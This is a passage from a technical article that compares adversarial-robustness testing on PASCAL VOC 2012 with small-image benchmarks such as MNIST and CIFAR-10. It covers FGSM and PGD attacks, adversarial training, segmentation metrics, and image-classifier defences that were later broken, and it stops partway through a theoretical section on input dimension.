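# Testing adversarial robustness on PASCAL VOC 2012 compared with small-image benchmarks

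## The benchmarks and what a robustness test measures

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone has deliberately altered its input to make it fail. In computer vision, the alteration is usually a faint pattern computed for a specific image and often invisible to people. For years, researchers tested their many proposed defences mostly on two datasets of very small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (thumbnail photographs). In *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*, Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2017) objected that this left it unclear how networks behave on harder tasks and real-world images. They ran tests on street scenes and on PASCAL VOC, a set of ordinary photographs from the web, most of them about 500 pixels wide. Results on VOC and CIFAR-10 are difficult to compare because the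 two datasets differ in much more than image size.

### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an input altered by a small, deliberately computed perturbation so that a model gets it wrong. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) makes "small" precise in a formal definition that uses two classifiers, the model and a human annotator. The perturbation must change the model's answer but not the human's, and the original and altered images must lie within a fixed distance of each other as the human perceives them.

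Nobody can compute that last distance, so researchers use a cruder limit instead. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make to any colour value. Colour values in an ordinary image file run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move each one up or down by at most 8, about 3% of the range. In symbols, the limit is ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where δ is the perturbation and ‖δ‖∞ is the largest absolute value among its entries.

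The significance of a given perturbation size depends on the images. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attacked MNIST with ε = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about eight times 8/255. Such a large ε was justifiable because MNIST digits are nearly black and white, so each pixel amounts to "ink" or "no ink", and people can easily read the altered digits. On a photograph from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled web images, they changed a network's answer with a perturbation no bigger than the smallest step an 8-bit image can store.

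### How the attacks work

A white-box attack is one computed with full knowledge of the model, including its gradients. Training a network means working out, for every weight, which way to nudge it so that the loss (a number for how wrong the answer is) goes down. The attacker does the same calculation for the pixels and pushes the loss up. The one-step version is the fast gradient sign method, FGSM, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced:

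x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x; θ), y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, f the network with weights θ, and L the loss. The gradient has one entry per colour value. FGSM uses only the sign of each entry and moves the corresponding colour value by the full ε in that direction.

FGSM is the strongest possible attack on a linear model when each input can change by at most ε. If the output is a weighted sum of the inputs, adding ε to every input with a positive weight and subtracting it from every input with a negative one raises the sum as much as possible. With n inputs and weights of average size m, the output shifts by ε·m·n, so many invisible changes can add up to a large one, and models with larger inputs may be more vulnerable. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that real networks are close enough to linear for the attack to work on them too. On MNIST at ε = 0.25, a maxout network,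 an early design built from piecewise-linear units, misclassified 89.4% of the FGSM examples with an average confidence of 97.6%. A convolutional version misclassified 87.15% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.1.

Networks are not exactly linear, though, and a gradient computed at the original image may be a poor guide further out. Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each of them:

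x₀ = x,  xₜ₊₁ = clip( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(xₜ; θ), y)) )

The step size is α. If a colour value moves more than ε from its original value, the clip operation returns it to the edge of the budget. For example, suppose a colour value starts at 100, with ε = 8 and α = 2 on the 0–255 scale, and the gradient is positive at every step. The value rises to 102, 104, 106 and 108, then stays at 108 because clipping undoes any further increase. Many implementations start from a random point inside the budget instead of from x itself.

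The tester chooses the number of steps. Arnab and colleagues, who call the method iterative FGSM, used a rule that gives ten steps of size 1 at ε = 8, only two more than are needed to reach the limit of the budget. Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, gave every attack they compared 300 iterations. FGSM and PGD also have a targeted form, in which the attacker replaces y with a chosen wrong class and subtracts the step instead of adding it, to drive the network towards that class.

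A model's clean score is its score on unaltered images, and its robust score is its score on the same images under attack. The robust score is only an upper bound on the model's true robustness, since a better attack might find perturbations that this one missed. A defence can accidentally widen the gap between the robust score and true robustness. Suppose a defence shrinks each image and enlarges it again before passing it to the network. If an attacker computes gradients for the network alone, the resizing will partly remove the resulting perturbation, and the defence will look more effective than it is. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence, so in this case it would also compute the gradient through the resizing step. Arnab and colleagues insisted on adaptive attacks and cited four earlier papers that had not used them.

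In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the target network's gradients. Attackers commonly compute the perturbation on another network instead, and it often works on the target too. Goodfellow and colleagues generated adversarial examples against a defended MNIST network, and an undefended one misclassified 40.9% of them.

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, is a fixed set of four attacks that needs no manual tuning. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks image classifiers by their accuracy under standardised attacks, mainly AutoAttack, and offers many of the ranked models for download.

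### Adversarial training

The best-known defence is adversarial training: training a model on adversarial examples computed against it as it learns. Its objective has two layers:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

E stands for the average over the training images. The inner maximum represents an attacker looking for the worst perturbation within the budget, and the outer minimum represents a defender looking for weights that keep the loss low under that perturbation. The inner problem is too hard to solve exactly for a deep network, so the defender runs an attack and treats the perturbation it finds as the worst case. The quality of the defence therefore depends on the quality of that attack.

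Goodfellow and colleagues trained with a single FGSM step, using a loss that weighted the clean and altered images equally. Their maxout network's error on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size had almost no effect, leaving the error at 86% or above, because random changes mostly cancel out while computed ones add up. The improvement was against FGSM, however, and Arnab and colleagues recount that Kurakin and co-workers later found networks trained on one-step examples to be as vulnerable to iterative attacks as ordinary networks. Madry and co-workers then used PGD, an iterative attack, to generate the training examples, and most authors now use "adversarial training" to mean this method.

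Adversarial training with ten PGD steps per weight update adds ten forward and backward passes through the network, so it takes about eleven times as much computation as ordinary training. Most laboratories have enough computing power to do this on images 32 pixels wide, which is probably part of the reason so much of the research stayed with images that small.

### The datasets

LeCun, Cortes and Burges, in *The MNIST Database*, describe 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, each 28×28 pixels. They scaled black-and-white scans to fit a 20×20 box and centred the result, so the grey levels come only from smoothing at the edges. The first 5,000 test digits are cleaner and easier than the last 5,000, which matters when researchers attack only part of the test set to save time.

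CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32×32 pixels, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, spread evenly over ten classes such as airplane, cat, frog and truck. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* states that the classes are mutually exclusive. "Automobile" covers saloon cars and SUVs, "truck" covers only big trucks, and neither includes pickup trucks. MNIST and CIFAR-10 are the small-image benchmarks, with images about 30 pixels wide and one label each.

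ImageNet also gives each image a single label, but its images are larger photographs rather than thumbnails. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the version that researchers normally use, which comes from an annual competition and has 1,281,167 training, 50,000 validation and 100,000 test photographs in 1,000 classes. The photographs vary in size, and classifiers commonly work on a crop of 224×224 pixels. A single label fits a real photograph less well than it fits a thumbnail. An image labelled "strawberry" may also contain an apple, so the competition let a program name five classes and counted the answer as right if one of them matched the label. ImageNet also matters to VOC because the backbone of a segmentation or detection network, the part that extracts features, has usually been trained first as an ImageNet classifier.

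PASCAL VOC (Visual Object Classes) was a yearly competition too, and 2012 was its last edition. Everingham and Winn (2012), in *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes Challenge 2012 (VOC2012) Development Kit*, list twenty classes: person, six animals, seven vehicles, and six household things such as bottle, sofa and potted plant. The main tasks use the same classes in different ways. In classification a program decides, for each class, whether the photograph contains at least one such object. In detection it draws a box around every object. In semantic segmentation it assigns a class to every pixel, and here a twenty-first class, background, takes in everything that belongs to none of the twenty. (There were also smaller tasks about people's actions and body parts.)

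Classification and detection have 5,717 training and 5,823 validation images. Segmentation has only 1,464 and 1,449, because outlining an object takes easily ten times as long as drawing a box around it, according to Everingham, Eslami and colleagues in the organisers' retrospective, *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*. The outlines are approximate. Annotators marked a border about five pixels wide around each object as "void", and the scoring ignores void pixels.

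Since 1,464 images are few for training a deep network, most papers add annotations, usually from the Semantic Boundaries Dataset of Hariharan and co-workers, which brings the training set to 10,582 images. Arnab and colleagues added a second collection and reached about 70,000. Some of the extra images are also in VOC's validation set, and removing the overlap left them with 346 of the 1,449 validation images. Results reported on "VOC validation" in two papers may therefore come from different images.

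Robustness papers report validation scores because the organisers never released the labels of the 2012 test set. Entrants uploaded their predictions to a server, one entry per method. That suits a competition but makes a robustness test nearly impossible, because the attacker needs the correct labels to compute the loss and a new score for every attack and every budget. The four attacks and eight budgets of Arnab and colleagues would have required 32 uploads per network. The drawback of using the validation set is that authors can tune on the same images they report results for. The organisers had told entrants to tune on validation data and to run once on the test set.

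Papers on object detection often use the 2007 edition instead, because its test labels are public. According to the documentation page *Pascal VOC Segmentation Dataset*, no later edition comes with a test split. The dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, lists 4,952 of the 2007 edition's 9,963 images in the test split.

### How large is large?

The average VOC 2012 validation image measures 469×387 pixels, according to ImageNet (2013), which compares the two competitions. Photographs are often 500×375, and Deci's *VOC* (2023), an automatic statistical summary, lists the same two numbers as the median height and width. A photograph of that size has 500 × 375 = 187,500 pixels, each with three colour values, so an attacker can change 562,500 numbers.

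| Dataset | Image size in pixels | Input values | Decisions per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28×28, grey | 784 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32×32, colour | 3,072 | 1 |
| ImageNet, usual crop | 224×224, colour | 150,528 | 1 |
| PASCAL VOC 2012, segmentation | 500×375, colour | 562,500 | 187,500 |
| Cityscapes, segmentation | 2048×1024, colour | 6,291,456 | 2,097,152 |

A VOC photograph has about 183 times as many input values as a CIFAR-10 image. Images in Cityscapes, a set of street scenes from car-mounted cameras with 19 classes, have eleven times as many values as VOC photographs. These ratios use the original image sizes. Arnab and colleagues halved the height and width of Cityscapes images for all networks because some could not fit the full images into memory. Many VOC experiments also resize or crop images.

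An attack on a classifier has to change one decision, whereas an attack on a segmentation network has to change more than 100,000 with a single perturbation. Croce and colleagues call this a much harder optimisation problem. The raw count somewhat exaggerates the difficulty, because neighbouring pixels tend to be right or wrong together. A network that mistakes a horse for a cow, for example, gets thousands of pixels wrong at once.

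### Pixel accuracy, mIoU and mAP

The score for a single-label classifier is accuracy, the share of images it labels correctly. The nearest equivalent in segmentation is pixel accuracy, the share of pixels labeled with the right class. If 90 of an image's 100 pixels are background and 10 belong to a bird, a network that labels every pixel as background misses the bird but still has a pixel accuracy of 90%.

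Mean intersection over union, mIoU, is stricter. For each class it divides the overlap of predicted and true pixels by their union:

IoU = true positives / (true positives + false positives + false negatives)

and then averages over the classes. In the example, background scores 90/100 = 0.90 and bird scores 0, so the mIoU is 45%. Now suppose that another network labels 10 pixels as bird and gets 5 of them right. Bird scores 5/15 = 0.33, background scores 85/95 = 0.89, and the mIoU rises to 61%, while the pixel accuracy is still 90%. An attack that wipes out a few small objects can therefore ruin the mIoU and barely touch the accuracy. On VOC the average runs over all 21 classes, and the pixel counts come from the whole test set together, so the standard mIoU is not an average of scores for single images.

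Papers differ in whether they count background pixels, so each one needs checking. Croce and colleagues note that many authors leave these pixels out of training or scoring. Croce and colleagues include them, arguing that no realistic attacker could alter only the pixels that belong to objects. Arnab and colleagues also report a ratio, the IoU under attack divided by the IoU on clean images. A network that falls from 70% to 35% has a ratio of 50%, the same as one that falls from 40% to 20%.

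Detectors have their own score, mean average precision (mAP). A predicted box counts as correct if its IoU with a true box exceeds 50%, and a second box on the same object counts as an error. The scorer sorts all boxes of a class by the detector's confidence and goes down the list, tracking precision (the share of boxes so far that are correct) and recall (the share of true objects found so far). Average precision is the area under the precision-recall curve, after a smoothing step that sets the precision at each recall level to the highest precision at that level or above. Suppose the test set contains two cars and the detector produces three boxes, of which the most and least confident are correct and the middle one is wrong. Precision is 1 after the first box, which finds one car, and 2/3 after the third, which finds the other, so the average precision is ½ × 1 + ½ × 2/3 = 0.83. The mAP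 is the mean over classes. If bicycles were the only other class and scored 0.50, the mAP would be 0.67.

An attacker can lower this score without hiding any cars. Adding two false boxes ranked above the three original boxes reduces the average precision for cars to 0.40. Until 2009 the organisers used a different formula, which sampled the curve at eleven fixed levels of recall and would give 0.85 instead of 0.83 for the original boxes. Papers that use the 2007 test set may use either formula.

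### What changes between CIFAR-10 and VOC

Moving a test from CIFAR-10 to VOC segmentation changes four things at once. The input grows from 3,072 values to roughly half a million. A CIFAR-10 image has one label from a set of mutually exclusive classes, while a VOC photograph contains on average 2.7 annotated objects from 1.5 classes, and the average object's bounding box fills about a fifth of the image. The task changes from classifying the whole image to classifying each pixel, and the metric changes from accuracy to mIoU.

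If a defence keeps half of its clean score on CIFAR-10 and a tenth of it on VOC, the difference could come from any of four factors: image size, image content, task or metric. Other comparisons partly separate them. Going from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet changes the size and content, and multiplies the number of classes by a hundred, but keeps the single label and the accuracy metric. Resizing the same pictures changes almost only the size. Comparing classification with segmentation on the same VOC photographs changes the task and metric but keeps the size and content fixed. Reporting both pixel accuracy and mIoU for one attacked network shows how much of a drop comes from the metric.

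## Defences that worked on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but not on larger images

All the defences in this section protect image classifiers, so the task and the score are the same on every dataset, and none of the evidence bears on segmentation. MNIST and CIFAR-10 differ in content but hardly in image size, while ImageNet differs from both in content, image size and number of classes. Most of the evidence dates from 2016 to 2018, when researchers were proposing defences quickly and others were breaking them about as quickly.

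### Adversarial training on the two small datasets

The most successful defence of that period was adversarial training with PGD. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a small convolutional network on MNIST at ε = 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. They used 40 PGD steps of 0.01 for each training example. With ordinary training, the same network scored 99.2% on clean digits and 6.4% under FGSM. With adversarial training, it scored 98.8% on clean digits and 89.3% under the strongest attack they tried, which took 100 PGD steps from each of 20 random starting points.

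The CIFAR-10 experiments used ε = 8/255 and a much larger network. Ordinary training gave a clean score of 95.2% and a robust score of 3.5% under 20-step PGD. Adversarial training lowered the clean score to 87.3% and raised the robust score to 45.8%.

The attacker on MNIST could change each pixel value by up to 0.3, or 76.5/255, which is nearly ten times the limit on CIFAR-10, yet fooled the network on far fewer images. Mądry and colleagues called the CIFAR-10 robustness "still far from satisfactory", though someone who had seen only the MNIST figures could have thought the problem almost solved.

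### Why thresholding protects MNIST digits

Much of the difference comes from MNIST's nearly black-and-white pixels. Suppose a program rounds each pixel to 0 or 1, with the threshold at 0.5, before the network receives it. An attacker with ε = 0.3 can raise a blank pixel from 0 to 0.3 or lower an inked one from 1 to 0.7, but rounding restores both to their original values. Only grey pixels between 0.2 and 0.8, mostly at the edges of strokes, can cross the threshold. Colour values in a photograph spread over the whole range, so rounding them would ruin the picture, and many would be close enough to the threshold for a tiny change to flip them.

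Software that reads handwriting routinely converts a scan to black and white first. *Assessing Threat of Adversarial Examples on Deep Neural Networks* (2016) argued that skipping this step might explain almost all the success of adversarial examples on MNIST.

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, measured how much robustness rounding alone provides. They ran many attacks on each network and counted an image as robust only if all of them failed. At ε = 0.3, an ordinary network scored 0%, a network with a rounding step in front, trained only on clean digits, scored 64%, and the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues scored 88%. For both defended networks, a perturbation of 0.34 was just large enough to fool the network on half the images. Rounding blocks the gradient, which could have weakened the attacks,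 so Schott and colleagues used an approximate gradient and added attacks that need no gradient. *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation* (2019) also found that a rounding step made MNIST classifiers about as robust as adversarial training did, with less training time.

Adversarial training seems to have led to the same trick. Mądry and colleagues found that the first layer of their MNIST network used only 3 of its 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight. Each of these filters computes ReLU(αx − β), where x is a pixel, α and β are constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. The output stays at 0 for any pixel that the attacker cannot push past a threshold.

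They then built these features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, and PGD fooled it on every test image. This seems inconsistent with the 64% that Schott and colleagues measured. A likely explanation is that the learned filters block only changes below the threshold and pass on changes to inked pixels, whereas full rounding removes both. If so, the later layers must handle the changes that get through, which they had learned to do in the adversarially trained network.

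A threshold also stops only small changes to many pixels, not large changes to a few. When the attacker could change any 12 pixels by any amount, the adversarially trained network scored 0% and the ordinary one 19%. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes how the model also becomes insensitive to changes that matter. If someone adds a grey stroke of brightness 0.45 that turns a 3 into an 8, a person reads an 8, but rounding erases the stroke and the model classifies the image as a 3 with high confidence.

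Schott and colleagues proposed a defence that learns a separate generative model for each digit and picks the digit whose model best accounts for the image. It reached 99% accuracy on clean MNIST digits but only 54% in a preliminary CIFAR-10 experiment, so it was a poor classifier there even without an attack.

### Ten ways of detecting adversarial examples

Some researchers tried to detect and reject altered images instead of classifying them correctly. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten such detectors from seven papers and defeated all ten. Where the detector was a separate network, they combined it with the classifier into a single function with one extra class, "adversarial". They then searched for the smallest perturbation, measured by Euclidean distance, that moved the image into a wrong class other than "adversarial".

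The average distance needed to fool an unprotected network was about ten times smaller on CIFAR-10 (0.169) than on MNIST (2.05), with pixel values between 0 and 1. The gap per value is even wider, because a CIFAR-10 image has four times as many values. A typical change is about 19 steps out of 255 on MNIST and less than one step on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner attribute this to CIFAR-10 images being harder to classify, which makes a wrong answer easier to induce.

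When the initial distance between the original and altered images is that small, even a large relative increase may provide no practical protection. One detector, which monitored the inner layers of a CIFAR-10 classifier, forced the attacker to increase the distance by 34%, from 0.169 to 0.227, but people still could not tell the altered images from the originals.

Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector worked on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10. It used principal component analysis, which describes each image as a mixture of patterns, ordered by how much of the variation in the dataset they account for. Adversarial digits contained unusually large amounts of the last patterns. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the blank margin around the digits. The top two rows of pixels are blank in 99.9% of images, so the last patterns consist almost entirely of margin pixels, which the usual attacks changed slightly.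 An attacker who knows this can leave the margin unchanged. CIFAR-10 photographs have no such margin, and the same analysis found no detectable difference between clean and adversarial versions of them.

Feinman and co-workers built a detector that flagged an image if its activity in the classifier's last hidden layer was unlike anything produced by training images of the same class. On MNIST, it caught even strong attacks when the attacker did not know about it. Attackers who did know had to change images by an average distance of 3.81 instead of 2.05, enough for people to start noticing. The detector failed on CIFAR-10, where it rated 80% of the adversarial images as more typical of their class than the originals. Carlini and Wagner left open the reason for this difference.

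Another detector from the same group was an exception. It switched off random parts of the network and checked whether repeated answers agreed. On CIFAR-10, attackers had to change images 95% more to evade it, a slightly larger relative increase than on MNIST, although the altered photographs often still looked the same as the originals.

Carlini and Wagner concluded that testing on MNIST alone is not enough. On CIFAR-10, defences with only MNIST results typically had an inaccurate classifier, had a detector that missed even FGSM attacks, or were weaker than competing defences. They considered CIFAR-10 a reasonable test for now and expected that better defences might eventually need testing on ImageNet.

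### One-step adversarial training on ImageNet

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, had already applied adversarial training to ImageNet. They trained Inception v3, a standard Google classifier, on 50 machines, and replaced half of each batch of images with adversarial examples. They made these by taking one gradient step towards the class the network rated least likely, with a maximum perturbation drawn at random up to 16/255. They avoided using the true label because of an effect they named label leaking. A one-step attack computed from the true label leaves a regular pattern in the image, and a network can learn to infer the label from it. The network's accuracy on adversarial examples may then exceed its accuracy on clean images.

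The defence worked very well against the kind of attack used in training. At 16/255, the defended network scored 73.9%, close to its clean score of 77.6%, while an ordinary network scored 29.5%. But an attack that took many small steps towards the least likely class reduced the defended network's score to 1.5%, against 0.7% for the ordinary network. Even at a budget of 2/255, the defended network did only slightly better than the ordinary one, at 29.1% against 23.3%.

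One-step training also fails on CIFAR-10, so the problem isn't specific to larger images. Mądry and colleagues trained their large network on FGSM examples, and it scored 95.1% under FGSM, higher than its clean score of 90.3%, which looks like label leaking again. Under PGD it scored 0.0%. A researcher could have discovered this failure on the small images with little compute.

Adversarial training with multi-step attacks worked on CIFAR-10, but Kurakin and colleagues gained no robustness when they tried it on ImageNet. They suspected that the task needed much larger networks. The MNIST experiments of Mądry and colleagues lend this some support, because their smallest networks assigned every image to the same class when trained against PGD. The ImageNet attack also always started from the clean image, whereas PGD training on the small datasets started from a random point within the perturbation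 budget.

### Adversarial logit pairing

In 2018 a new method seemed to have closed the gap. A classifier computes one score per class, called a logit, before converting the scores to probabilities. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, argued that ordinary adversarial training gives a network no indication that an altered image resembles its original more than it resembles other images of the same class. They added a penalty for any difference between the two sets of logits:

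loss = J + λ · (1/m) · Σᵢ D( f(xᵢ), f(x̃ᵢ) )

J is the usual adversarial-training loss on a batch of m images, xᵢ is a clean image, x̃ᵢ is its adversarial version, f(x) is the logits for input x, D measures the distance between f(xᵢ) and f(x̃ᵢ), and λ is the weight of the penalty.

On small images, logit pairing brought modest gains over adversarial training alone. The robust score rose from 93.2% to 96.4% on MNIST at 76.5/255, and from 44.4% to 46.9% on SVHN, a set of small photographs of house numbers, at 12/255. The gain was much larger on ImageNet, where the score rose from 3.9% to 27.9% at 16/255 under targeted attacks of up to ten steps.

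Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked the released ImageNet model with more PGD steps. Raising the number from 20, the default in the released code, to 100 reduced the score substantially. With up to 1,000 steps, the score fell to 0.6%, and the attacker obtained the chosen wrong class 98.6% of the time. Plots showed that the loss surface around test images was bumpier than an ordinary network's, so the attack needed more steps to succeed. Kannan and colleagues accepted the result for the released model but said that their published figures came from other, unreleased models.

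Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, compared the same methods on three datasets, the third of which was Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes and 64×64-pixel images. They first ran PGD with common settings, then searched for better step sizes and repeated the attack from many random starting points. Each cell in the table below gives the robust score under the common settings, then under the strongest attack. Logit squeezing is similar to logit pairing but needs less computation, because it penalises large logits and uses no adversarial examples. The logit-pairing row is for a version that learns to classify from clean images only and uses adversarial examples only in the pairing penalty.

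| Training method | MNIST, 76.5/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% → 5.0% | 27.0% → 1.7% | 12.8% → 0.8% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 96.0% → 88.9% | 23.6% → 10.7% | 17.2% → 0.8% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% → 88.0% | 16.0% → 6.7% | 25.5% → 16.3% |

Scores can't be compared across columns because the budgets and networks vary and the Tiny ImageNet attacks were targeted, which is harder for the attacker. But within a column, every method faced the same attack. Under the strongest attack, logit pairing did at least as well as adversarial training on MNIST and CIFAR-10, though with 1,000 test images the MNIST difference is too small to mean much. Choosing between the two methods from these results would have led to the wrong choice for Tiny ImageNet, where logit pairing fell to nearly zero and adversarial training still scored 16.3%.

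This is probably the clearest case in this literature of a ranking that reverses on a harder dataset. It does not show that image size caused the reversal, because Tiny ImageNet images are only twice as wide as CIFAR-10 images and the dataset has twenty times as many classes. Adding the pairing penalty to full adversarial training also barely changed robustness on Tiny ImageNet, raising the robust score by 0.2 points, though it lowered the clean score by 4.2.

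### Defences tested on ImageNet that failed anyway

In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) wanted to clean images before classifying them. They began with a denoising autoencoder, a network that compresses an image through a narrow middle layer and reconstructs it without the noise. Earlier researchers had tried this kind of defence on MNIST, where digits survive the compression because they contain little detail. On ImageNet, a convolutional version blurred out so much detail that accuracy on clean images fell from 76.7% to 58.3%.

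Liao and colleagues next added connections that carry fine detail around the narrow layer. This restored the clean score to 75.3%, but the score at a perturbation size of 16/255 was only 13.8%, slightly below the undefended network's 14.4%. The denoiser had removed most of the perturbation, but the classifier's successive layers amplified what remained until it changed the answer. So they trained the denoiser to match the classifier's logits for the clean image instead of the image's pixels. This version scored 76.2% on clean images and 69.2% at 16/255, and a closely related one won a 2017 competition against 106 other teams.

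*Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection* (Prakash, Moran and colleagues, 2018) also proposed a defence for large photographs. The method replaces about a hundred randomly chosen pixels, mostly away from the main object, with random nearby pixels, and then smooths the image. This noise is meant to disrupt carefully computed perturbations while having little effect on the classifier. On ImageNet photographs that the network had classified correctly before the attack, one strong attack cut accuracy to 4.8%, and the defence restored it to 98.0%.

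Athalye and Carlini, in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, reduced the accuracy of both defences to 0% on ImageNet using PGD at 4/255, a smaller budget than the original tests allowed. The denoiser is an ordinary neural network, so they computed the gradient through the denoiser and classifier together. Pixel Deflection has no usable gradient because swapping pixels is not a smooth operation. They ran it as normal to get the classifier's output and replaced it with a smooth approximation to compute the gradient.

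Both original tests used large, varied photographs and a thousand classes. Prakash and colleagues left out PGD, saying that it "do[es] not scale well to large images", but included an iterative version of FGSM, which is nearly the same attack. More seriously, neither paper tested an adaptive attack. The attackers knew the classifier's weights but computed their perturbations as though the defence were absent. Liao and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that "oblivious" would be a better name for their white-box attacks. Athalye and Carlini replied that any serious attacker would consider the possibility of a defence, so resisting an oblivious attacker has little practical value.

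Li and Li tested one of the ten detectors on ImageNet, where its first stage caught 80% of adversarial examples with no false alarms. Carlini and Wagner found that, against a stronger attack on MNIST, the first stage caught 62% of adversarial examples and raised false alarms on 37% of clean images. The full detector rejected over 92% of clean digits and caught only 8% of adversarial ones. In this case, a strong attack on small images was a more informative test than a weak attack on large ones.

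### The case for keeping small benchmarks

Adversarial training on large images takes a lot of compute. Kannan and colleagues used 53 graphics processors for about six days to train one classifier on ImageNet with PGD. Compute also limits how thoroughly anyone can attack a model. Mosbach and colleagues started PGD from 10,000 random points for every MNIST image but from only 100 on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. For some MNIST images, the attack succeeded from only a few of those points. Without the thorough search, logit squeezing would have scored 39.0% for robustness on MNIST instead of 5.0%.

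Small networks are also easier to understand. Mądry and colleagues found the threshold filters because their MNIST network had few enough weights to inspect, and Carlini and Wagner could trace a detector's success to specific rows of pixels. CIFAR-10 also has standard attacks and perturbation budgets, so readers can compare a new defence with dozens of earlier ones.

Carlini and Wagner left ImageNet out of their study, reasoning that a defence which fails on MNIST and CIFAR-10 does not need to be tested on ImageNet, which is harder to defend. By their comparison, fooling a CIFAR-10 classifier takes changes about three times as large as fooling an ImageNet one, and MNIST takes changes ten times as large.

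A defence that fails on small images will usually fail on larger ones too, but there are exceptions. Pixel Deflection depends on there being plenty of background around the object, and a small image may have very little, so failure on CIFAR-10 would not prove that it fails on larger photographs. If a defence does not depend on image size in this way, failure on a small benchmark is strong evidence against it, but success is much weaker evidence in its favour, as logit pairing showed. CIFAR-10 is therefore a good first test because it takes little compute, provided that the attack is adaptive and nobody treats passing as the final result.

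MNIST itself is not solved either. Schott and colleagues would call it solved only when a network has at least 99% clean accuracy and its adversarial examples look to people like digits halfway between two classes. The network of Mądry and colleagues did not meet that standard, because the perturbations that fooled it made little sense to people.

### Later results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Adversarial training eventually worked on ImageNet, with larger networks and much more computation. By 2024, the leading models on RobustBench correctly classified roughly three quarters of CIFAR-10 test images under attack at 8/255, up from 45.8% in 2017, and the leading ImageNet models correctly classified roughly 60% at 4/255. The difference between the two 2024 figures does not measure the effect of image size, because the ImageNet attacks are limited to perturbations half as large, which makes defence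 easier, and the classifier has to choose among 1,000 classes instead of ten, which makes it harder.

Robustness research still uses MNIST, sometimes to test unusual designs. *Binarization as an Attack Surface in Weightless Neural Networks* (2026) uses it to study networks that look up stored patterns in memory tables instead of multiplying inputs by weights. These networks need binary inputs, so thresholding is part of the model, not an added defence. The experiments include both random changes and deliberate attacks designed to push pixels across the thresholds.

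## Experiments that change only the image size

The ranking of two defences reversed on Tiny ImageNet, but that dataset differs from CIFAR-10 in its classes as well as its image size. To isolate size, several research groups have produced one set of pictures at several sizes and trained a separate network on each version. This keeps the classes, the task and the scoring method the same. All these experiments use classifiers, so they test the effect of the number of pixels, not of segmentation or mIoU. Enlarging a picture adds pixels but no information, whereas shrinking one also removes detail, and this difference affects the results.

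### Why more pixels should help an attacker

There is a theoretical reason to expect larger images to be easier to attack. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, started from what a small perturbation does to the loss. To first order, which means treating the loss as a straight line near the image, a perturbation δ raises the loss by

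g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_dδ_d

where d is the number of colour values and gᵢ is the gradient for the i-th of them. The FGSM step, δᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ), makes every term positive and gives the largest rise:

rise in loss ≈ ε · (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |g_d|) = ε · ‖g‖₁

The budget limits the largest change to any pixel value, and the dual of that norm is the sum of the gradient's absolute values, ‖g‖₁. If the budget instead limited the Euclidean length of the perturbation, the dual norm would be the Euclidean length of the gradient.

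If a typical gradient entry has size |g|, the rise is about ε · d · |g|. Doubling the number of inputs would leave it unchanged only if each entry halved, and in a newly initialised network the entries shrink more slowly than that. Take a single neuron that multiplies each of d inputs by a random weight and adds up the results. With weights of a fixed size, its output would grow with d. To prevent this, the standard initialisation draws weights with variance 1/d, so a typical weight is about 1/√d. The gradient for an input is simply its weight. Treating the neuron's output as the loss gives

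rise in loss ≈ ε · d · (1/√d) = ε · √d

The output for an ordinary image does not grow with the number of inputs, d, because its positive and negative terms mostly cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues predicted damage proportional to d because they did not account for weights shrinking as d grows.

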